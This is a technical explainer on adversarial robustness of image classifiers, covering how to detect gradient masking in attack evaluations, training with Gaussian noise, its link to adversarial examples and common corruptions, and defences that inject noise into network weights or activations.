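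Some of the comparisons used percentages of different totals. A weak attack fooled about 52 images and its stronger, many-step version fooled 163, but the weak attack appeared more successful, by 39% to 16.3%. Its rate was calculated only from the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while the stronger attack's rate was calculated from all 1,000.

Ling and colleagues ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 80% and 0% accuracy, the average is 57%, but an attacker would use the third. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image, rather than only the result of the single strongest attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% by this per-image measure.

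In DEEPSEC's own results, attacks on the digits succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This should have been a warning, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so an attack that works properly cannot do worse with the larger budget.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Even a correct attack on the right model can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget, because the model's gradients don't lead to them. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere because rounding is flat there. PGD then has no direction to follow, but the images that fool the model still exist. A network's loss can also be so jagged that the slope at one point doesn't help predict the loss at nearby points, and fresh random noise can have a similar effect.

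Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described the signs of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Most of them rest on one principle, that an attacker with more power should never do worse. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a full set of healthy results, for an adversarially trained network:

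| Comparison | Healthy result | Accuracy of this network |
|---|---|---|
| One step or many | Many steps do more damage | 76.31% after one PGD step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Black-box or white-box | White-box does more damage | 59.17% with examples from another network, 43.65% with its own gradients |
| Growing budget | Accuracy keeps falling | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy reaches zero | 0% at 255/255 |
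| Random search | Finds nothing that PGD missed | No adversarial examples in 100 random tries per image |

The opposite result in any row points to masking. If one step does more damage than many, the longer search is probably getting stuck close to its starting point. A black-box attack can beat a gradient-based one because it doesn't use the masked gradients. Accuracy must collapse at an unlimited budget, since changing each value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey. The random search in the last row uses rather few tries, given that Carlini and colleagues advise at least 10,000 per image.

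The number of steps is harder to interpret. If doubling the steps lowers the model's accuracy, the attack had not finished. If accuracy stays the same, the attack may have converged, or the gradient may be zero, in which case more steps won't help. Increasing the perturbation budget distinguishes these cases, because an attack that has converged will then fool the model on more images, while one stuck at a zero gradient will not. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that took a million.

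### Zero gradients in a ballot scanner

Masking can appear in a network that nobody has tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using images of 40 by 50 pixels. Nearly all the networks were more than 99.9% accurate on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles.

When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on one of them, a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear bubbles they tried. They traced the cause to rounding, the same problem that Croce and Hein had met in a published defence. For one filled-in mark, a ResNet-20 gave the classes "mark" and "blank" scores of 49.218 and −48.582. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each and divides by the sum:

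e^49.218 ≈ 2.37 × 10²¹ and e^−48.582 ≈ 7.96 × 10⁻²²

The probability of "blank" should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned 0. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the two scores is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this by the slopes of the earlier layers, so every entry of the input gradient is also zero. For a similar mark with scores of 18.516 and −18.059, the smaller probability was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was not zero.

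The fix was a loss based on the raw scores. The DLR loss needs a third-highest score, which doesn't exist with two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the margin between the two scores. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under APGD. One was trained only on clear bubbles, and the other also on borderline marks.

| Training images | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
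|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

Both cross-entropy rows show signs of masking. In the first, accuracy rises with the attacker's budget, and in the third it stays at 100% even when the attacker may change every pixel completely. The single-step attack, FGSM, also did more damage than the multi-step attack, PGD, on the network trained on clear bubbles. At 64/255, FGSM cut accuracy to 50%, while PGD left it at 100%. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain why the zero gradients did not stop FGSM as well.

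But the invalid test happened to give the right result for that network at 8/255, where accuracy was also 100% under the better attack. Signs of masking mean that a test is not evidence about the model's robustness either way, so the model may still be robust.

The tolerance for error is small when counting ballots. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race with a 2% margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank and a dishonest printer puts an adversarial bubble on every ballot. If the classifier reads one in ten of these bubbles as a vote, the loser can win. The researchers know of no real counting machine that uses these models.

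### How far the signs can be relied on

A model can pass all five tests and still look robust only because the attack was weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) shows this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that passes the tests but loses most of its apparent gain once the attack averages over the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defences that pass, although their robustness had been overestimated. In these defences, one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. The attack still makes progress, so the tests don't detect the problem.

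Pintor and colleagues therefore look at the path of the attack as well as its final score. They compute six indicators, each linked to a known fault and a remedy, and applied them to defences whose published tests they suspected or knew to be wrong. Each test used 100 images:

| Defence | Fault in the original test | Accuracy before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Probabilities rounded to 0 and 1, so no gradient | 95% | 1% |
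| k-winners-take-all | Jagged loss, and PGD returned its last image | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten PGD steps | 48% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial inputs | Steps too small, because PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ran on the model without the compression | 74% | 1% |

A standard adversarially trained network triggered none of the indicators and stayed at 48%. Switching to a better automatic attack was not always enough. APGD with the DLR loss still left the detector at 68% and JPEG compression at 70%, because it did not account for the detector or the compression step.

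The indicators can also raise an alarm that is hard to interpret. On Carmon2019Unlabeled, the RobustBench model from the walk-through, APGD with an unlimited budget failed on three or four images out of ten, depending on the loss. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published robustness of this model and five others is unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for Carmon2019Unlabeled, because AutoAttack's three gradient attacks agreed closely on its accuracy and Square lowered it less. It is more likely that APGD works poorly with an unlimited budget on this model than that the model's measured accuracy at 8/255 is far off.

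### The checks in order

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically. Some useless defences would pass theirs, and some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, don't satisfy every item. The list below combines their advice with Pintor and colleagues' procedure, which checks for broken gradients before running a full attack.

1. **Fix the target.** State the threat model, measure clean accuracy, and attack the complete system, including any filter or detector.
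2. **Test the attack on a model that should fail.** An undefended CIFAR-10 network should drop to about 0% at 8/255. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code or the settings.
3. **Inspect the gradients on about ten images.** If a gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it, use the raw scores in the loss, or replace the awkward component with a simple substitute in the backward pass only (BPDA). Then shift each image by tiny random amounts, no more than 0.001 in L2. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, a single gradient is unreliable and the attack should average over many nearby points.
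4. **Run a many-step attack from at least ten random starts.** Make sure that the code keeps the best image it finds and not just the last.
5. **Check that the attack has finished.** If the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss, add steps or adjust their size. Then double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further.
6. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** If the curve ever rises, or levels off above zero, try another loss.
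7. **Try attacks of different kinds.** Run a one-step attack, one that uses only scores, one that uses only labels, one built on a similar model, and random noise. If any of them fools the model on an image where the main attack failed, find out why.
8. **Design an attack against this particular defence.** Ask what in the defence could make standard attacks fail, and change the loss or the gradient accordingly. It also helps to remove the parts of the defence one at a time. If the model still looks robust without the part that is supposed to protect it, something else is blocking the attack.
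9. **Count an image as correct only if every attack failed on it.** Report the settings, the library version and the spread over repeated runs, and release the model so that others can attack it.

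## What does training on noisy data protect against?

The simplest noise defence adds random noise to the training images and changes nothing else. The finished network contains no randomness, so the standard attacks work on it as usual.

### Gaussian augmentation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this training method as a defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst change within the budget. Gaussian augmentation minimises the average loss over random changes:

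min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + ξ, y) ], with each entry of ξ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here ξ is a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers, one for each input value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Zantedeschi and colleagues approximated the average with ten noisy copies of every training image, each with the original label. Drawing random numbers takes far less computation than running an attack on every image.

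They argued that adversarial training protects a network in only a few directions, usually one per image, while noise covers many. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the paper on ART, lists independence from any particular attack as an important advantage of training on noisy data. ART can add noisy copies to a dataset or put noise on the existing images.

The user has to choose σ. Zantedeschi and colleagues set it to roughly the largest change that a person would not notice, which they judged to be 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. Noise at that level has an L2 length of about 2.8 over a whole image, more than five times RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. Later researchers mostly tried several values and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the altered images they cared about.

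In the first results, Zantedeschi and colleagues found that noise training made a network harder to fool with white-box FGSM. The average change needed to fool it, relative to the norm of the image, rose from 0.202 to 0.440, compared with 0.226 after adversarial training with FGSM. But on CIFAR-10, with adversarial examples built on another network, the benefit depended on the attack. Accuracy rose from 51.55% to 59.96% under FGSM but fell slightly, from 77.79% to 76.61%, under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They did not test PGD, so their white-box figures probably overstate the protection.

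### Why noise makes a network smoother

Training with noise is much older than this defence. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that adding a small amount of noise has almost the same effect as penalising the network's sensitivity to its input.

Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f − t)². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

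f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σ ξᵢ fᵢ + ½ Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ fᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to input i, and fᵢⱼ are the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The noise has mean zero, so every term with a single ξᵢ disappears. The entries are independent, so ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ and to σ² when they are the same. To order σ², this leaves

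average loss ≈ ½(f − t)² + (σ²/2) Σ fᵢ² + (σ²/2)(f − t) Σ fᵢᵢ

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the slopes. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop's main result is that it drops out. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training brings f(x) close to the average target for each x, so f − t averages to almost zero. Training with noise then amounts to ordinary training plus the penalty (σ²/2) Σ fᵢ². Penalties on a function's derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisation.

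Suppose two pixels have the same value in every training image. The functions 3x₁ and 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ then fit the data equally well. Their squared slopes sum to 9 and 4.5, so at σ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.045 and 0.0225, and training with noise favours the function that uses both pixels. That function is more robust to an L2 attacker, who can change the output by ε times the square root of the sum of squared slopes, or 3ε for the first function and 2.1ε for the second. It is no more robust to an L-infinity attacker, who can change the output by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 3ε for both. The penalty therefore matches L2 budgets better than L-infinity budgets.

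Classifiers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two classes, Bishop's penalty becomes (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · Σ zᵢ², where p is the predicted probability and zᵢ are the slopes of the raw score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so the penalty puts little weight on the score's slopes for images that the network already classifies confidently.

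All this holds only when the noise is small enough for the higher-order terms not to matter, and people use larger noise in practice. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared noise training with an explicit penalty on the gradient of the loss, after tuning the strength of both. On CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise, an ordinary network scored 47.1%, the network with the penalty 67.6%, and the noise-trained network 87.8%. If the small-noise formula explained the benefit, the last two figures should have been close.

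They also found that a network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05, and higher loss for both weaker and stronger noise. The formula rules this out, because in it the average loss is lowest without noise and grows with σ². They call this σ-overfitting. It happens because, with thousands of inputs, random noise nearly always has almost the same total length, σ√n for n inputs. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.05, the length is 2.8 and varies by only about 0.04. The noisy copies therefore lie on a thin shell around each original image, and the training objective doesn't constrain the loss inside the shell. Zantedeschi and colleagues had expected Gaussian noise to make a network's confidence fall gradually with distance from a training image, but they demonstrated this on toy data with two inputs, where the length of the noise varies a lot.

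### Random noise and chosen changes

An attacker can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. To see how much more, suppose that the boundary between the correct class and the others is flat near an image and lies at L2 distance d. Noise parallel to the boundary has no effect. Only the component pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that component is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The network makes an error when this number exceeds d. If μ is the error rate under noise, then

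μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If a network is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away from the image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise is about 5.5 long (0.1 × √3,072). A chosen change of length 0.23 therefore causes an error, even though the network correctly classifies 99% of copies with random changes of length 5.5. For an ImageNet photograph with the same σ and error rate, the noise is about 39 long and the boundary is still 0.23 away.

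Real networks show a similar gap between random noise and adversarial attacks. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs until an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified them. The median L2 length of the noise required was 39. An attack with an L2 budget of just 0.12 cut the same network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%.

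They then trained the network on noise and attacked it again, using 200 steps per attack:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | L2 attack, 0.12 | L-infinity attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training gave some protection without reducing clean accuracy. But the L-infinity attack in this test could change each pixel value by only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, a sixteenth of what RobustBench allows for ImageNet. The adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy under either attack.

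The gain can be much larger against small L2 changes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that training with noise of σ = 0.08 raised accuracy from 12.86% to 92.84% under attacks of length 0.15. The noise had an average length of 4.8, or 32 times the length of the attack. The flat-boundary formula roughly predicts this result, since at σ = 0.08 it puts the boundary more than 0.15 away from any image whose noisy copies the network misclassifies less than 3% of the time.

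### Do adversarial examples follow from errors in noise?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argue that, given how often networks misclassify noisy images, we should expect errors very close to the clean image, and that no strange property of the decision boundary is needed to explain them.

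To test this, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. Noise training raised the tolerable noise level more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance to the nearest error less.

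Noise errors in one class can predict the distance to that class fairly well even when another class has a much closer error. In one ImageNet example, a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an "indri" error at only 0.024.

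Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier of any kind has an error rate μ below one half on noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best possible case. The networks they tested were already close to this limit, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise. However, the theorem covers only the noisy copies. For the clean image in the middle, the argument rests on the experiments. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies, does give a proven distance for the clean image.)

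The error rates needed for useful protection are very low. The table applies the flat-boundary formula to an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and adds the average error rates of networks that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at each noise level:

| σ | Length of the noise | Error rate needed for a boundary 0.5 away | Actual average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 4.2 | about 1 in 80 billion | 9.6% |
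| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% | 37.8% |

Images differ widely around these averages, and a network can be safe on the easy ones. But for a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. For these images, the formula puts the nearest error within a distance of 0.31. More noise training does not easily fix this, because the networks overfit. At σ = 0.15, accuracy in noise was 99.9% on the training images but only 77.5% on the test images.

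Some of the evidence suggests that noise errors are not the whole explanation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the predicted line, and its errors were further away than its performance in noise implied. The link failed completely for an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It resisted small L-infinity changes, but its accuracy at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a trick that works only on such images. The network can erase small changes by comparing each pixel with a threshold, and its boundary is then far from flat. So a network can become more robust to attacks without becoming more accurate in noise. The "natural consequence" in the paper's title is a good approximation for ordinary image networks, but it does not hold for every network.

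The link is still a useful check on other defences. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had appeared to work because they masked gradients, including JPEG compression, coarser colours and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test needs no gradients, so masking cannot distort it, and it takes little computation. Failing it is a good reason to suspect a defence, although the digit network shows that a defence that fails is not necessarily useless.

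### Blur, snow and other changes that nobody chose

Noise training may be more useful against common corruptions, the changes that cameras, weather and file formats make to pictures. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 corruptions to the test images, each at five strengths. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

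A network trained on Gaussian noise does better on the noise corruptions. Researchers disagreed about whether it also does better on other corruptions. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues found that training with noise over the whole image cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C by 11% relative to an ordinary network, but by only 0.5% when they excluded the noise corruptions. A year later, Rusak and colleagues found a clear benefit. Noise training raised their ResNet-50's accuracy from 42.3% to 47.1% on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, and from 39.2% to 49.4% on all 15.

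Rusak and colleagues trained differently from Ford and colleagues, whose gains on ImageNet-C had been smaller. They started from a finished network and continued its training, a procedure known as fine-tuning. They added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and they treated σ as a setting to tune, with the best value at about 0.5. Ford and colleagues had trained from scratch, with noise on every image and a σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues also ran their method on the same type of network, Inception v3, with σ fixed at 0.4. Averaging the published results by group gives these gains over ordinary training:

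| Inception v3 on ImageNet-C | Noise group | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | +3.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Rusak and colleagues | +19.7 points | +4.9 points |

The two methods differ mainly on the noise corruptions and are nearly equal on the rest. The file format plays a large part in that difference. The public version of ImageNet-C consists of JPEG files, and the compression slightly alters the noise. On the strongest Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues' network was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly but only 10% accurate on the compressed files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions of an image. Protection can therefore depend on details that were absent from training, even within one kind of corruption.

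Kireev and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, found that noise on every training image lowered accuracy on the weather and digital groups. The table gives group averages calculated from their results for each corruption:

| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary training | Noise on all images, σ = 0.05 | Noise on half, σ = 0.1 | Adversarial training, L2 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 81.6% |
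| Blur | 74.8% | 75.7% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Weather | 86.3% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Digital | 79.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Fog alone | 88.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Contrast alone | 76.4% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| All 15 | 74.6% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Clean images | 95.1% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |

The losses come mainly from two corruptions, fog and low contrast. On snow, frost, pixelation and JPEG compression, the same network beat the ordinary one by 3 to 11 points. Leaving half of the images clean, as Rusak and colleagues do, reduces σ-overfitting and turns the loss on the digital group into a gain. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, since noise training helps with most corruptions if the training also includes clean images, but hurts performance on fog and low contrast.

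Ford and colleagues also found that training on noisy images made networks much less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images, and adversarial training has the same weakness. This is plausibly because both methods make a network less sensitive to small differences between pixels. Fog and low contrast shrink all the differences in a picture, including the ones the network needs to recognise the object.

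The best noise level also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2% by training with σ up to 0.1, but accuracy fell to 74.7% with σ up to 0.4. In Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.5 worked best. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, which probably makes it easier for a network to average out the noise and still recognise the object.

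### The cost in clean accuracy, and newer methods

Noise training usually lowers clean accuracy by less than adversarial training at the standard budgets, where the loss is 7 to 9 points. In the table above, noise training lowers it by 2.6 points with noise on every image and 1.9 with noise on half. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 75.9% without noise, 75.5% with σ = 0.1, 74.2% with σ = 0.4 and 72.4% with σ = 0.8. Fine-tuning can almost eliminate the loss. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, its clean accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%, while training from scratch gave them worse results. Kireev and colleagues trained from scratch on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with noise on half of the images. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points, but accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 55.2%.

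Gontijo Lopes and colleagues reduced the loss of clean accuracy by adding noise only to a square patch of each image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 96.6% with patches, compared with 94.1% with noise over the whole image and 96.2% with ordinary training. The average error on corruptions other than noise fell by 14%. On ImageNet-C, however, the tuned whole-image noise of Rusak and colleagues gave higher accuracy on corruptions other than noise, at 47.1% compared with 43.7% for patches.

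Rusak and colleagues also replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, which learns the distribution of pixel noise that most confuses the classifier. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to fool the classifier rose to 137, compared with about 75 after ordinary noise training. But accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that random noise is effective but optimising the distribution of the changes brings larger gains.

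By 2021, other kinds of augmentation had overtaken plain noise on corrupted images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix, which blends several differently altered versions of each picture, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95.0% on clean images. Training with noise on half of the images gave 85.0% and 93.2%, even though Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Noise is now often combined with other augmentations, as in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), which adds Gaussian or impulse noise to AugMix and other methods.

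Adding a small share of noisy images to the training data may be enough to protect a network against similar noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied both the strength of the noise and the share of noisy images in CIFAR-10 training. With as little as 5% noisy data, the loss on noisy test images fell substantially. Noise of σ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance between results on noisy and clean images, while σ = 0.5 worsened results on clean images, especially when a large share of the training data was noisy. This experiment tested the networks on the same kind of noise they had trained on. According to *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, robustness to one natural change mostly does not transfer to others, with limited exceptions among noise and brightness changes.

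## What does noise inside the network add?

Gaussian augmentation adds noise only to the training images. Several defences also add noise to a network's inner layers, and most of them keep adding it when the trained network makes predictions.

### Random self-ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer before every convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image). The noise layer adds a new random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each value passing through it. On CIFAR-10 they set the noise's standard deviation, σ, by hand to 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others. To classify an image, they run the network several times with new noise (about ten runs give nearly all the benefit), add up the class probabilities and choose the class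 with the highest total.

The noise has to be added during training as well as at prediction time. When Liu and colleagues added it only at prediction time, accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 20%. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that raising the prediction-time noise to σ = 0.02 reduced a network's accuracy to chance, and that only training with noise restored it.

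Each training step uses a single noisy run, while the prediction averages the probabilities from many. Training on single runs still reduces an upper limit on the loss of the averaged prediction, because the loss of the average can never exceed the average loss (Jensen's inequality). For example, suppose two runs give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their losses, −log p, are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, so its loss is 0.36.

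Liu and colleagues tested random self-ensemble with Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to the randomness, at fixed values of the constant c. At c = 0.03, accuracy was 86.06%, compared with 8.93% for an undefended network and 47.93% for the Gaussian augmentation of Zantedeschi and colleagues. But c weights the attack's success and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and at c = 0.01 even the undefended network kept 30.38%, so these figures can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than random self-ensemble in the same test but took about ten times as long.

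### Parametric noise injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, combined noise with adversarial training and let the training set the noise level. Their method, PNI, takes a block of numbers v, normally the weights of one layer, and replaces each entry with

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ, with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in v, so α sets the noise level relative to their spread. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is 0.1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.005. Every layer has its own α, which starts at 0.25. Backpropagation treats the drawn noise as a constant, so the derivative of the loss with respect to α is the sum of ηᵢ · ∂L/∂ṽᵢ over the block. Gradient descent can therefore adjust α like any other parameter.

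The objective gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

min over θ and α of E[ ½ L(θ̃, x, y) + ½ max over allowed δ of L(θ̃, x + δ, y) ]

where θ̃ is the network's parameters after adding the noise. PGD approximates the inner maximum with the noise switched on, and the noise stays on at prediction time.

Rakin and colleagues tried noise on the input and on the activations too, but noise on the weights gave the highest accuracy under PGD. Besides PGD and FGSM, they also tested Carlini and Wagner's attack and two black-box attacks. The average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose from 2.39 to 2.63 on a ResNet-18, but stayed at 1.97 on a widened ResNet-20.

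### Keeping the noise from vanishing

Noise normally makes it harder to fit the training images, so gradient descent tends to remove it. When Rakin and colleagues trained PNI on clean images only, α fell from 0.25 to less than 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. Adversarial training only partly counteracted this. In a ResNet-20, the first five layers ended with α between 0.049 and 0.771, while no later layer exceeded 0.033.

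Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, blamed this shrinkage for PNI's limited gains and designed their method to prevent it. Learn2Perturb adds noise to the activations after each convolution, with a separate strength θ for every activation. After 20 passes through the data without noise, training alternates between two steps. One updates the weights with the noise strengths fixed, and the other updates the noise strengths with the weights fixed. The loss has an extra term for each strength,

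−γ · √θ / τ

where γ sets the weight of the term and τ grows slowly as training goes on. The slope of this term is −γ/(2τ√θ), so gradient descent pushes θ upwards, five times as hard at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.25. The growth of τ gradually weakens the push so that training can settle. A fixed minimum for θ also stops any of the noise from disappearing.

Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, had the opposite problem on a larger network, a WideResNet, where the learned noise grew so strong that training slowed down and the results got worse. They added a penalty to hold it back. Their method generalises PNI by letting the noise on different weights be correlated ("coloured"). The covariance matrix of the noise is

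Σ = Λ + VVᵀ

where Λ is diagonal and gives each weight its own independent noise. V has one row per weight and, in their experiments, five columns. Each column belongs to one random number that shifts many weights together, in fixed proportions. PNI is the special case without V. A full covariance matrix for 10,000 weights would have 100 million entries, but V has only 50,000.

Another way to avoid the problem is to take the noise out of the training objective. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* computes the covariance from how recorded attacks change a layer's activations and fixes the overall strength before retraining the later layers.

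### Random weights and dropped activations

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined this idea with adversarial training. Each weight has a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every run of the network draws new weights. Training minimises the loss on adversarial examples plus a small multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each weight's distribution is from a reference distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s₀:

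KL = log(s₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½

The first term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so it also keeps the noise from vanishing. For a weight with mean zero, the penalty is 0 at σ = s₀ and about 4.1 at σ = s₀/100.

Liu and colleagues made each prediction by averaging the probabilities from 10 to 20 draws of the weights. Their PGD attack drew new weights at every step, and raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 made little difference. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one.

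The table compares adversarial training with and without added noise on CIFAR-10. All four methods stay random at prediction time. The first three rows use a ResNet-20 and seven-step PGD, and the last uses a VGG network and a perturbation budget of 0.035, or about 9/255.

| Method | What is random | Clean accuracy, without → with noise | Accuracy under PGD, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
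| PNI | Weights | 83.8% → 84.9% | 39.1% → 45.9% |
| Coloured noise | Weights, with correlations | 83.8% → 78.5% | 39.1% → 48.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | Activations | 83.8% → 83.6% | 39.1% → 51.1% |
| Adv-BNN | Weights | 80.3% → 79.7% | 31.1% → 45.4% |

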